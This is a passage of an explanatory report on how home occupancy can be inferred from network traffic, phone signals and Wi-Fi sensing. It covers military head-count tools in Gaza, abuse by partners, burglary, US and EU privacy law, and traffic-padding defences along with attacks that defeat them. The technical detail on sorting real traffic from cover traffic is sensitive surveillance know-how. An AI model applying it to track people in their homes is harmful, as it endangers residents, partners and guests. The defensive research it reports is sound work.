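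people in the building = pre-war residents × (current use in the block ÷ pre-war use)

If a building had 20 residents and half the neighbourhood had left, the estimate should be 10. But if power cuts had disconnected half of the remaining phones, phone use would be down to a quarter of its old level and the formula would give 5. If the 10 residents who stayed had also taken in 10 relatives, the true number would be 20, four times the estimate.

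Just Security notes that phones may lack power or a working network, and that families crowd together in wartime. Failed phones always make an estimate of how many people are in a building too low. Crowding can make it too low for the buildings where people shelter and too high for the buildings they left, which are emptier than the average for the block.

It also raises the problem of people who carry no phone, such as young children and some elderly or disabled people. The formula partly allows for them, because they had no phones before the war either. But that works only if they left at the same rate as everyone else, and people too frail to travel are more likely to have stayed.

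The pre-war head count may also have been too low. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the military's evacuation website. Its population figures matched a ten-year-old census, and more than a quarter of Gaza's residents had been born since then. The data also listed the surnames of the largest extended families in each block.

The New York Times found that the military often relied on this "crude statistical model" instead of extensive surveillance of a single building, according to ThePrint. Just Security reports that American and Israeli officers had warned that the method was inaccurate, and that the military rarely tried to count the civilians killed after a strike. Without those counts, the military could not check the estimates against actual deaths.

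Human Rights Watch warns that such a tool could lead commanders to conclude wrongly that an area held few or no civilians. It could not establish when, where or with what other intelligence the military used its digital tools. It therefore documents that the system was used and describes a serious danger, but does not link a particular death to a wrong count.

Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) reports that the military did not answer the detailed questions the organisation sent on 13 May 2024. In a statement about its data tools in general, quoted by the NZ Herald, the military said they had, "if anything", "minimised collateral damage" and made human decisions more accurate. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the military told The New York Times that its methods follow the rules of law and that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. Fortune (2024) quotes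 the military denying that it uses AI to identify "terrorist operatives", but that denial concerns a separate system for rating individuals. None of these quoted replies gives an error rate for the head counts.

Another Israeli tool, "Where's Daddy?", is used to infer whether a particular person is present, rather than whether a building is occupied. According to press reports, it uses phone locations to alert operators when somebody they have marked as a target enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. The organization considers phone location too inaccurate for this purpose, partly because people in a war zone often change phones or numbers.

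A correct alert also endangers anyone else in the house. It shows that the target's phone has arrived, but not how many relatives are there. A wrong alert could direct an attack at a home where the target isn't present.

### Partners and former partners

In June 2018 The New York Times reported that connected home devices were appearing more often in domestic abuse cases. According to the summary of the article in *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018), such devices can give one person in a home power over another, and abusers can use them to watch and control people. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020), where IPV stands for intimate partner violence, cites the same article alongside research on spyware in abusive relationships.

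This is good evidence that abusers use smart-home devices, but not that they analyse traffic. Someone with the account password has little reason to, because many router apps list the devices on the network by name, and some show when each one was last connected. There appears to be no published estimate of how many people use these apps to track a partner or former partner.

A former partner may know which phone is the woman's, when she leaves for work and what the home's traffic looks like when she is out. That would be a large advantage over the strangers in the research. The Louvain program, for example, did poorly in the single resident's flat when it had been trained only on data from the students' flat.

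These inferences can be wrong. In the San Diego office study, iPhones sometimes switched off their Wi-Fi for up to three hours while their owners sat at their desks. A jealous partner who saw the same gap in a router app might take it as proof that the phone's owner had secretly gone out. A correct inference could do more harm, for instance if it revealed that someone had started visiting a lawyer or a shelter every Tuesday.

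Getting a provider's records through a formal request is much harder. In a civil case, which would include most divorces, Comcast's guidance requires an order signed by a judge, and the subscriber must receive notice and a chance to object. Somebody who still has the password to the router's app can check it without a court order or notice to the subscriber.

### People who never agreed

Interviews with smart-home device owners are a poor guide to how the devices affect other people in the home. None of the owners interviewed for *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* mentioned that one household member might use the devices against another. The researchers caution that this was not the study's main focus and that their interviews do not represent everyone's experience. They also note that people at risk in their own homes are less likely to volunteer for such research, so manufacturers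 may not hear about the problem.

Guests, children, cleaners and carers are also easy to miss because they did not buy the devices and usually can't see the app. A guest's phone can stand out because it is new to the network. A cleaner's phone that joins the Wi-Fi every Thursday leaves a rough record of their hours, as the phones of staff and students do in the logs of employers and universities. A tenant whose landlord runs the building's network has even less control over who keeps such a record.

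These people could lose money or their employer's trust because of errors. A carer who sits for two hours beside a sleeping patient may generate as little traffic as an empty house, and a family that checked the log might conclude that the carer had left. With Comcast's pet filter on, a small child's movements may not trigger an alert. These examples are hypothetical, but they are based on errors that researchers or the company have described.

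Comcast's terms for WiFi Motion make the customer "solely responsible" for obeying any laws that apply to its use, so a customer who wants to record a babysitter's movements also decides whether that is allowed.

### Burglary

There appears to be no police report or court record of a burglar who used a home's traffic to find out that it was empty. In the closest cases, burglars used radio equipment to disable security systems rather than to detect whether anyone was home. Police in Edina, Minnesota, linked nine burglaries over six months to thieves who jammed Wi-Fi cameras and alarms. The thieves decided when to break in by watching houses in wealthy neighbourhoods, according to TechSpot's *Minnesota burglars are using Wi-Fi jammers to disable home security systems*. In Connecticut, burglars who also carried a jammer had learned about the alarm from the homeowner's co-worker, according to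 The Star's *Thieves use WiFi jammers to disable home security system in burglary* (2023).

According to FindLaw, metadata helped police solve one series of break-ins by a South American crime ring whose members also used jammers. Police identified them about two months later with the help of cell-tower data, phone records and licence-plate readers.

Techdirt's *Burglars With Wi-Fi Detectors?* (2003) doubts a claim that thieves had found laptops to steal by detecting home Wi-Fi, because nobody had explained how they knew. There is better evidence for a similar claim about cars. According to Bitdefender, a crime prevention specialist at the San Jose police confirmed that thieves were using Bluetooth scanning apps to find parked cars with laptops, phones and tablets inside. Entrepreneur reports that police in California later issued a public warning, noting that a device in sleep mode can still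 send a detectable signal.

Car thieves do use radio metadata when a single scan with a free app can reveal something to steal. Using it to find an empty house takes longer and is less reliable, since even LeakyBeam's "empty" results would often be wrong in a home that is usually occupied. Ringing the doorbell is quicker and needs no equipment.

The lack of recorded cases is only moderate evidence that burglars don't do this. Police may find a jammer at the scene, and its use interrupts the camera, but listening to network traffic leaves no trace. Detectives may also never ask how a burglar knew that a family was away. CREST's *Mapping smart home vulnerabilities to cyber-enabled crime* describes research at Cranfield University in England on how smart homes could help burglars, including when they look for suitable areas. It discusses possible crimes, and its figure of nearly 300,000 residential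 burglaries reported to police in a year includes burglaries of every kind.

Hackers could also steal presence data that companies store. After the launch of WiFi Motion, TechRadar's Alex Blake suggested that hackers might want such data to learn when homes are empty, The Next Web reports. No such theft appears to be on record. Stolen data would be more useful to a burglar than listening outside one house, because a week of motion events from thousands of homes would show which ones had had no motion for days.

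## What does the law say about people who never agreed?

In most buildings, someone has accepted an internet provider's terms, switched on motion detection or clicked through a workplace IT policy. But the data also covers children, lodgers and cleaners, who may not know there was anything to agree to.

American law depends mostly on who is watching. The constitutional protection restricts only the government, and many of the other rules each apply to a single industry. Under EU law, if the data concerns an identifiable person, companies, public bodies and many private individuals need a legal ground to collect it.

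### When police want to know who is home

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant to search a home. Collecting network metadata, though, doesn't require entering the home. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under lamps in his Oregon home pointed a heat camera at it from a car in the street. The government argued that the camera picked up only heat that had already left the house. The Court held, five to four, that this was a search because the agents had used a device that was not in general public use to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by entering it.

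Police who defended listening to radio signals that leak through a wall would be repeating the argument the government lost in *Kyllo*. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the technology is now in "general public use", since an ordinary laptop can pick up the feedback that LeakyBeam analyses and Comcast offers motion detection to its customers. The Court in *Kyllo* did not say how common a device must be before the protection lapses. In *United States v. Denson* (2014), officers used a handheld radar to check whether a wanted man was inside a house before they went in. The appeals judges acknowledged that the device raised serious questions but did not settle them, because the officers had enough other evidence that he was there.

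*Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), an appeals court ruling from Illinois, is even closer to occupancy inference. The city-owned electric utility installed meters that recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes, and a residents' group sued. The judges held that collecting these readings was a search, because the readings reveal what goes on inside a home, including when people are in. But they found the search reasonable without a warrant, because the utility wanted the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone, and the city had a policy of not giving it to police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that their answer could change if the city took readings more often or gave other officials easier access.

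The Louvain program used ten-minute windows, but a provider can time individual packets. Under the reasoning in *Naperville*, a city that ran its own broadband network and analyzed the traffic to infer when customers were away would be searching their homes. The city would also find the search harder to justify than the utility did, because it doesn't need to know who is away to run the network. But the ruling covers only public bodies and binds federal courts in only three states.

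Most providers are private companies, and police have long had easier access to what companies hold. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a business, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for the location records that mobile networks keep. The Court reasoned that people can hardly avoid carrying a phone, and that the records let police reconstruct someone's movements from before they were a suspect.

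The US Supreme Court widened that exception in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to list every phone within 150 metres of the building from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Officers narrowed the list in two further steps, and Google then named three users, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's Location History. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Kagan as saying that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do".

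Chatrie may still lose his case, because the justices sent it back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). ZwillGen, a law firm, calls the decision a significant extension of *Carpenter* that leaves other important questions to lower courts, in *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). One of those questions is probably whether the decision protects network traffic.

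The argument for protection is fairly strong when the data comes from a home. A provider's records reach back in time, as phone location records do, and having an internet connection is about as voluntary as carrying a phone. The US Supreme Court also relied on *Kyllo* for the point that protection does not depend on how much the police learn, so even a single evening's traffic could be protected.

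There are two good arguments on the other side. First, the justices stressed that Location History is the user's own, something like a private journal, whereas users don't keep their provider's session logs for themselves. Second, the justices left the older rule for dialled numbers in place, and a list of connections resembles a list of calls. Two federal appeals courts have refused to extend *Carpenter* to records of IP addresses, but those cases concerned linking an address to a customer, not working out a household's routine from its traffic.

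The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets the minimum that police need to get customer records from an internet provider. A subpoena gets them the times and lengths of a customer's sessions. For more detailed records, such as logs of each connection, they need at least a court order. To get one, they must give specific facts showing that the records matter to an investigation, which is a lower standard than for a warrant.

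### Consent at the door and on the network

Police can also ask one resident for consent to search the shared parts of a home, but *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006) held that this consent does not override the objection of another resident who is at the door. With a router log, the other residents may have no chance to object, because the account holder can show an officer which phones were at home on a given night without telling them.

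In the dormitory robbery case, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court reasoned that Alkiohn Dunkins had consented by contract, because he had accepted a college policy under which people who used the network agreed to the collection of their data and could expect no privacy. *Chatrie* weakens that reasoning because it does not treat switching on a service as giving up privacy. The college's search also resembled a geofence search, since it began with a place and a time and included several dozen students whom nobody suspected. But the college owned the network and kept the log for itself, so a court could still uphold the same search.

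A person who uses somebody else's network without permission has weaker legal protection. In the case of the investigator with the directional antenna, the Third Circuit held that following the signal was not a search, largely because the man being traced was connecting to his neighbour's router without authorisation. Police can make little use of that reasoning against people on their own Wi-Fi.

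### Identifiable by whom?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A MAC address contains no name, so whether it is personal data depends largely on who could link it to a person, and how easily. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a changing IP address was personal data for a website operator that could legally identify the visitor through the internet provider. It would not be if identification were illegal or took disproportionate effort.

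One case under this rule concerns the Dutch city of Enschede, which in 2018 began counting people in its centre with Wi-Fi sensors that picked up signals from passing phones. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the city €600,000 for processing phone owners' personal data without a legal ground (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2021). The regulator found no evidence that anyone had followed people around, but considered it a serious violation that the system made this possible (Wray, 2021). A city spokesperson replied that the city only counted people and did not follow them.

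The city had disguised the MAC addresses with a hash, a scrambling function that gives the same output for the same input, and cut off part of the result. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, the regulator's case rested on one scenario, in which an employee of the city or its supplier stands near a sensor early in the morning, when few people are about, sees the only person in range and matches them to the record. The Overijssel district court annulled the fine in early 2024. According to BarentsKrans' *Data & Privacy Update* (2024), the court ruled that a theoretical possibility was not enough, because the regulator should have examined whether anyone could reasonably be expected to use such a method. No appeal ruling appears to have been published.

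The sensors' supplier told Computable that the judgment established that its product met strict privacy standards. That claim goes too far if the regulator lost because it failed to prove its point. The scenario that failed in a shopping street is also much more plausible at a house. An observer who logs the devices at one address already has the address, and can match a phone to one of three residents by watching from a window for a few mornings.

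Regulators have not changed their position. In May 2024 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, and three regional authorities published *Wi-Fi Tracking Technologies*, which still cites the Enschede fine. They hold that a person is identifiable once an organisation can distinguish them from others and treat them differently, even without knowing their name, and that hashed MAC addresses are still personal data as long as somebody could reverse the hashing. Zwenne (2024), a law professor at Leiden, objects that singling somebody out is not yet identifying them. The Court of Justice partly supported each side in September 2025, when it held that the same pseudonymised data can be personal for the organisation that keeps the key but not for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying people.

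The European Commission has proposed adding a test of that kind to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. On 21 October 2026, member state governments agreed their own position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification of the data, privacy and cyber-reporting rules. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, this position would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so in late 2026 the existing definition still applies and its meaning is still disputed.

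A second European rule applies whether or not the data identifies anyone. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, known as the cookie rule, requires consent for reading information stored in somebody's device, with narrow exceptions. *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023), from the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, interprets the rule broadly to cover information that is not personal data, including a MAC address set by the manufacturer. The board finished the text in October 2024 with minimal changes, according to Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023).

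The rule applies when somebody actively takes steps to obtain the information, for instance by sending the device an instruction that makes it answer. It arguably covers strangers who time a phone's delivery receipts, though one could dispute whether a response time is information "stored" in the phone. Because the rule protects devices, it does not protect a person who is detected by Wi-Fi sensing while carrying no device. That person has to rely on the GDPR, which treats data about how someone walks as specially protected biometric data if an organisation uses it to identify them.

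### A neighbour who only listens

Suppose a man logs when the devices on the other side of his wall are busy. He never joins their network and decrypts nothing.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to him because he is not acting for the government. The federal Wiretap Act protects the contents of communications, meaning their substance, which doesn't include packet sizes or MAC addresses. A related statute on "pen registers", originally devices that recorded the numbers dialled from a phone, is more relevant. It bars anyone from recording the addressing and signalling information of electronic communications without a court order, with exceptions mostly for providers and consenting users. Read literally, it makes keeping his log a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

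But the literal reading is too broad, since it would also seem to cover any laptop that keeps a list of nearby networks. There appears to be no prosecution of a neighbour on facts like these, and the federal statute doesn't give the people next door a right to sue him. Stalking laws might help them more, but those laws often require conduct that causes fear, and people who don't know about the receiver aren't afraid of it.

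In the EU, the man would probably be breaking the law. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but in 2014 the Court of Justice refused that exemption to František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose security camera also covered the street and the entrance to the house opposite. Ryneš wanted to protect his family after being attacked at home. A man who only wants to know when the neighbours are out has no comparable interest to weigh against theirs, and he knows who they are. The AEPD takes a similar view of organisations. If a building's tracking system picks up devices in private homes behind a wall, the guidance treats this as a breach in itself, not just a risk to manage.

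The cookie rule less clearly applies to him, because he sends no instructions and only receives what the devices broadcast anyway. The EDPB says the rule "may still apply" where one party relies on a protocol that makes a device send information and another party receives it. That could describe Wi-Fi, but the wording is tentative enough that a court could easily disagree.

### A provider that sells "nobody home"

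An American provider that worked out which households were away and sold the list would face fewer legal obstacles than most customers expect. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may voluntarily give the government, but it expressly allows them to disclose customer records to anyone else, as long as the records don't include the contents of messages.

The Federal Communications Commission tried to close this gap in October 2016 with rules requiring providers to get customers' opt-in consent before using or sharing sensitive information, including browsing history. Congress repealed the rules in spring 2017, before the main provisions took effect, using a procedure that also bars the agency from issuing substantially the same rules again. Supporters argued that the rules burdened providers while websites, which collect similar data, remained free to use it. Opponents answered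 that people can avoid a website more easily than their only broadband company.

The Cable Act still forbids cable companies to disclose a subscriber's personally identifiable information without consent, with some exceptions. A Maine law requires opt-in consent from customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could act against a provider that promised not to sell personal data and then sold it. A 2021 FTC staff report on six large providers found that several combined data from different services and sorted customers into sensitive categories for advertising, and that some that promised not to sell data let others profit from it in other ways. The report did not find any provider selling information about whether buildings were occupied.

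All these protections operate through the subscriber. If the subscriber ticked a box to consent, that would also cover a lodger, an adult child or a live-in carer, who would have no chance to refuse.

Under the ePrivacy Directive, European providers must erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it to carry the communication or to bill for it, and they may use it for marketing only with the consent of the "subscriber or user" it relates to. A provider could argue that "or" means the subscriber's consent is enough. But under the GDPR, consent has to come from the person the data describes, and an "empty" label describes everyone who lives at the address. On that stricter reading, which fits the GDPR better, the provider would need consent from each of them.

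The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and the AEPD singles out systems that link behaviour to people by probability. When van Ypersele de Strihou moved classifiers from the students' flat to the single resident's, more than half of their "empty" labels were wrong. A company that sold such inaccurate labels about named households would struggle to defend them.

A recent Dutch case involved much less than this. According to DutchReview's *Your Odido router may have been sharing personal data*, routers from the provider Odido reportedly sent the names and MAC addresses of all devices in customers' homes to Lifemote, a foreign company that uses AI to manage home Wi-Fi for providers. A security tester found this by accident, and the privacy policy had not mentioned it. A member of parliament asked the government about the risk that such data could be used to recognise or follow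 households. In its April 2026 answer, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Boujdaini* (2026), the government agreed that MAC addresses and device names can be personal data. It left the regulator to decide whether Odido had broken the law and saw no reason for stricter rules on providers that use AI services.

### An employer that counts logins

A private American employer may generally log activity on its own network, because the Fourth Amendment does not bind it, the pen register statute makes exceptions for network operators, and employees usually consent through an IT policy. State laws mostly add a duty to notify people. New York requires employers that monitor staff's internet use to give written notice on hiring, but exempts some untargeted monitoring done only to maintain or protect the system. A total for the whole building might fit that exemption, but a manager's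 list of who came in on Friday would not. In California, employees of larger companies can also ask to see the data held about them. These rules offer little protection to a visiting contractor or a cleaner employed by another firm, whose phone may be in the same log.

In Europe, employers can rarely rely on consent, because staff may not feel free to refuse. They usually have to show that they have a legitimate interest, that they need this data to pursue it, and that employees' rights do not outweigh it. A system like UBC's, which needs only a head count to control ventilation, would have a good case in Europe, especially if it discarded the identifiers at once. An employer that kept logins by name to check attendance would have a harder case, because it would have to explain why it couldn't use door badges or ask the team leader. The AEPD warns that Wi-Fi tracking at work can reveal how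 long people spend in the toilets or whom they talk to.

Employees have some procedural protection too. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that employers should tell staff about monitoring before it starts. In Germany, technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour need the works council's agreement. Employers can argue that they pay for the building, the network and the working hours, and that they need logs for security whether or not anyone uses them to check attendance.

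The GDPR lets an employee whom a log wrongly marks as absent request the data and contest it. Uber drivers have used such access requests to defend their rights at work, according to *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026), which reports on a study by the European Trade Union Institute. The study concludes that the Digital Omnibus would weaken employees' data rights. The Commission's original proposal would let organisations refuse requests that they can show to be abusive, including those made for purposes other than data protection. An employer might well argue that a request from someone contesting a dismissal is abusive.

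## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A defence against occupancy inference has to change the visible pattern of a home's traffic, either by adding fake activity while the home is empty or by flattening the traffic so it looks the same whether or not anyone is in. Even with a perfect defence, an observer can still guess from the base rate, which was 76% in the single resident's flat in Louvain.

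### Sending at a constant rate

The most thorough method is to send packets of one size at fixed intervals, day and night. Each packet carries the device's data if there is any to send, and otherwise filler that the other end discards. Researchers call this independent link padding, because the schedule does not depend on what happens in the home. The traffic that an observer can measure stays the same when somebody walks past a motion sensor.

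Sending data at a constant rate causes either delays or extra traffic, because a device's normal traffic has peaks. A smart speaker sends most when somebody is talking to it. If the constant rate is lower than that peak, data queues up and the speaker answers late. If the rate matches the peak, the speaker has to send at that rate all night too.

In 2017 Apthorpe and colleagues found that 7.5 KB/s (about 19 GB a month) was enough for a home without devices that stream audio or video, and 40 KB/s (about 104 GB a month) for a home with them. They judged both acceptable because the largest North American providers set their monthly caps at about 1,000 GB. In *Keeping the Smart Home Private with Smart(er) IoT Traffic Shaping* (2018), Apthorpe, Huang and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the first study, called the same 104 GB excessive for all but the highest caps. The average home in the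 North American study of household traffic used 368 GB a month by April 2022, so 104 GB would increase its traffic by more than a quarter.

Both figures cover only smart-home devices. A film or a video call needs far more than 40 KB/s, so it would be visible above the constant stream. A provider that could no longer learn anything from the motion sensors could still see that somebody was watching television at nine in the evening.

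### Random cover traffic

Apthorpe and colleagues designed a cheaper method, stochastic traffic padding, which sends filler only some of the time. It has four steps:

1. The program picks one fixed burst of traffic, long enough and fast enough to contain anything the device normally sends when somebody uses it.
2. It divides time into periods as long as that burst.
3. Whenever somebody uses the device, it pads the real traffic until it matches the burst.
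4. In each period without real activity, it sends an identical burst of filler with probability q, starting at a random moment.

All of this runs inside a VPN, because an observer could otherwise use destination addresses to tell which bursts were real. The VPN server pads the replies and discards the filler.

An observer now sees bursts that look alike and has to guess which are real. If p is the share of all periods with real activity, the share of bursts that are real is:

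c = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

Apthorpe and colleagues call c the adversary's confidence, meaning the share of guesses that would be right for an observer with no other information.

Suppose p is 5% and q is 10%. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 contain real activity, and the program fills 95 of the other 950. The observer sees 145 bursts, of which 50 are real, so c is 34.5%. Doubling q to 20% lowers c to 21%. If q is 100%, every period is busy, c falls to 5%, and the method becomes constant-rate sending.

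The first small amount of filler provides most of the protection. Apthorpe and colleagues replayed 12 hours of ordinary traffic from an Amazon Echo, a sleep monitor and a Belkin switch. To hold an observer's confidence at 50%, each device had to send between 1.07 and 1.68 times its normal traffic. Holding it at 10% took between 1.44 and 6.17 times. These devices send so little that the filler for all three would come to about 11 MB a month at 50% and 71 MB at 10%. The recording contained only two or three uses of each device, so a busier home would need more filler.

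The formula scores single periods, which may last only a few seconds, but an observer can judge occupancy over hours. In the same example, suppose that each period lasts ten seconds, that the 5% applies while somebody is home, and that nobody triggers anything when the home is empty. An occupied hour would then have about 52 bursts and an empty hour about 36. An observer who labelled every hour with 44 or more bursts "occupied" would be right about 90% of the time, without knowing which bursts were real. This calculation treats the periods as independent. Real activity comes in clusters, so the true figure would differ, but the weakness would remain.

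The weakness comes from sending filler at the same rate at all hours. Apthorpe and colleagues allow for a program that takes recent activity into account instead, and they trained hidden Markov models to imitate real use. To hide occupancy, such a program would have to send more filler when the home is empty so that the hourly totals match, which their tests did not cover.

They also describe two ways an observer could sort real bursts from filler. People rarely run a dryer before the washing machine, so a dryer burst that comes first is probably fake. Treating the whole home as one device would prevent this. An observer who can interfere with the line could also drop packets during a burst and see whether the device resends them, which it would do only if the data was real.

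### More realistic filler

*Safeguarding User-Centric Privacy in Smart Homes* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes PrivacyGuard, a program that tries to make filler traffic more realistic. It runs on a hub or router and sends all traffic through a VPN. It collects the bursts of traffic each device produces, and a neural network generates extra examples for rarely used devices. A second network learns the household's routine and decides when to replay the bursts, so that, for example, the coffee machine does not appear to start at 4 a.m. PrivacyGuard then raises the quieter stretches of traffic to a threshold the user can adjust.

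Yu and colleagues first compared six earlier approaches:

| Approach | Chance that it fails to hide an activity | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Defence for the Tor anonymity network | 77.5% | 25% |
| Injecting fake bursts only | 87.2% | 97% |
| RepEL | 33.0% | 100% |
| Fake bursts plus partial flattening | 72.6% | 103.7% |
| Random padding | 54.3% | 165.9% |
| Tamaraw | 3.4% | 199% |

Defences with higher overhead do not reliably give more protection. Injecting fake bursts nearly doubles the traffic but still fails most of the time, because it leaves the real bursts unchanged. The Tor defence and Tamaraw come from research on hiding which websites people visit, and RepEL comes from research on electricity meters, so their designers did not tune them for smart homes.

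Yu and colleagues also tested occupancy directly, which few others have done. The attackers' average Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 0 is no better than guessing, was 0.22 with PrivacyGuard running and 0.47 with fake bursts plus partial flattening. If a home were occupied 76% of the time and attackers were equally likely to misclassify occupied and empty hours, about 35% of their "empty" predictions would be right under PrivacyGuard and about 50% under the other method. Picking hours at random would give 24%.

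Only one of the paper's five datasets comes from homes where people lived, although the paper describes its data as 31 devices from five smart homes and buildings. That dataset covers two townhouses for two weeks. Another comes from a laboratory where four graduate students used the devices, and the other three are public collections. The occupancy score is an average over four homes that the paper does not name.

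PrivacyGuard added about 27 MB of traffic per device per day, or 17 GB a month in a home with 21 devices. It is unclear how much less traffic this is than other defences add, because Yu and colleagues put the method with partial flattening at 73 MB in one place and 32 MB in another. PrivacyGuard also slowed devices a little. An Amazon speaker took 0.51 seconds to respond instead of 0.35, and a Belkin switch took 0.76 instead of 0.47. The remote server that imitates the makers' replies would cost a household $3 to $16 a month, depending on the cloud company.

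### Attacks on the defences

Cover traffic works only if an observer cannot tell it from real traffic. Engelberg and Wool (2021), in *Classification of Encrypted IoT Traffic Despite Padding and Shaping*, tested a version of stochastic padding. Apthorpe and colleagues had not specified the packet sizes, so Engelberg and Wool chose their own. They added between 1 and 80 random bytes to each packet, which left every device with a recognisable mix of sizes.

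A classifier trained on three hours of padded traffic from 14 devices identified which devices were active in half an hour of merged traffic, as a provider would see it, with precision and recall of at least 96%. This assumes that the observer knows which device models the home might contain and has recorded traffic from each in a laboratory.

They also tried to separate real activity from filler, one second at a time. Among the seconds that contained any traffic, 53% contained real activity. The program classified 81% of them correctly, and it was right about 77% of those it labelled real. In the formula's terms, this raised the observer's confidence from 53% to 77%.

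Disguising packet sizes adds little overhead. When Engelberg and Wool rounded the sizes up to a few fixed values, they could identify the exact set of active devices in only 8% of tests with 14 devices, down from 75%. They acknowledge that if every device sends same-sized packets at one constant rate, an observer can at most count the devices.

*I Still See You* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) comes from the same laboratory as PrivacyGuard and describes an attack on it and four other defences. The researchers plotted traffic rates as images, such as line charts and heat maps, at several time scales, and trained an image-recognition network on them. A defence that hides a spike at a scale of seconds may leave its outline visible over several minutes. On undefended traffic, the network recognised 14 kinds of activity with a Matthews coefficient of 0.72. The five defences lowered that to between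 0.36 and 0.50.

PrivacyGuard ranked worst of the five by that measure but best by F1, so the ranking means little. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ordinary classifiers averaged 0.96 on undefended traffic in the PrivacyGuard study, whereas the best of them reached 0.39 in Wang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different mixtures of data, but a gap this wide suggests that the scores depend heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues used a single public dataset, labelled the activities themselves and did not test occupancy. However, an observer who can recognise activities can usually infer occupancy, since most activities require somebody to be there.

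They also tried imitating a device the home does not own, for instance by replaying a Google speaker's traffic in a home with an Amazon one. This lowered the attack's score to 0.12, the best result in the study. The test was only a first trial, and an observer who learned which devices the household owned could ignore the imitated traffic.

Newer designs mostly try to hide which devices a home has. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Worae and Mastorakis, 2025) combined six techniques, including padding, packet splitting and random delays. Five classifiers that had recognised devices with at least 91% accuracy did much worse afterwards, in one case falling to 5%. A neural network retrained on the disguised traffic recovered to between 32% and 50%, depending on the dataset and the type of retraining. No other classifier was retrained, but a random forest trained without disguised traffic still reached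 about 65% on one dataset, so a retrained one might do considerably better.

Padding every packet to the size of the largest added an average of 1,274 bytes per packet, while random padding added 127. Random delays added no data but held each packet for 0.07 seconds, and they left the random forest 93% accurate on the largest dataset. Baena and colleagues describe a newer form of stochastic padding that adjusts its settings to recent traffic, and other schemes that aim for a mathematical privacy guarantee. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026) describes its method, also aimed at device recognition, as "resource-aware".

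### The neighbour's view

A router can pad traffic only after the traffic has crossed the home by radio, so a neighbour can pick it up unpadded. Baena and colleagues therefore distinguish shaping on the router, which works only against observers beyond the router, such as an internet provider, from shaping on the device, which also works against neighbours.

Padding does nothing against Wi-Fi sensing and may help the eavesdropper. Zhu and colleagues' program detected people more often when a device sent more packets, so a device that sent filler all day would make people easier to detect. Connecting televisions and desktop computers by cable removes their Wi-Fi signals, but this isn't an option for phones and battery-powered sensors.

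The defence most people already have is a changing MAC address. Phones regularly broadcast short messages called probe requests to find networks, and these used to include the phone's permanent address. According to *Can Machine Learning Break Wi-Fi Privacy* (2026), Apple introduced random addresses with iOS 8 and Microsoft with Windows 10, before IEEE added the practice to the Wi-Fi standard.

Observers can still recognise a phone after its address changes, because its probe requests contain fields that stay the same. The requests' timing and signal strength also help to group them. *Persistent Device Identity for Network Access Control* (2026) cites a 2024 system called Bleach that linked random addresses to the right device with up to 99% accuracy. According to the paper, such methods work less well when many devices are present, and every software update changes the fingerprints. *StateFi*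 (2025) recognises devices from the order and timing of the messages that manage their connections.

Randomising a phone's MAC address does less to hide occupancy than to stop somebody being followed across a city, because a receiver outside a house only needs to detect that a phone is there. A phone also usually keeps the same random address on a network it has joined, so a neighbour can learn its routine without knowing the real address.

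The 802.11bh amendment (IEEE, 2025) is designed to let a network's owner recognise returning devices even when their MAC addresses change. The abilities it preserves include detecting a device's arrival "in a trusted environment". Homeowners can use this to have the lights come on when they get home, and employers can use it to tell when staff arrive.

A second amendment, 802.11bi, is meant to improve privacy more broadly. IEEE's *P802.11bi* (2021) authorised the work in February 2021, and IEEE published the result on 23 October 2026. A draft abstract from IEEE (2025) describes changes to the radio signal and the rules for sharing the channel. Few home devices are likely to support it yet, and the cheap sensors that reveal the most may never receive an update. Better address protection would not stop motion sensing either.

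### Cheaper measures

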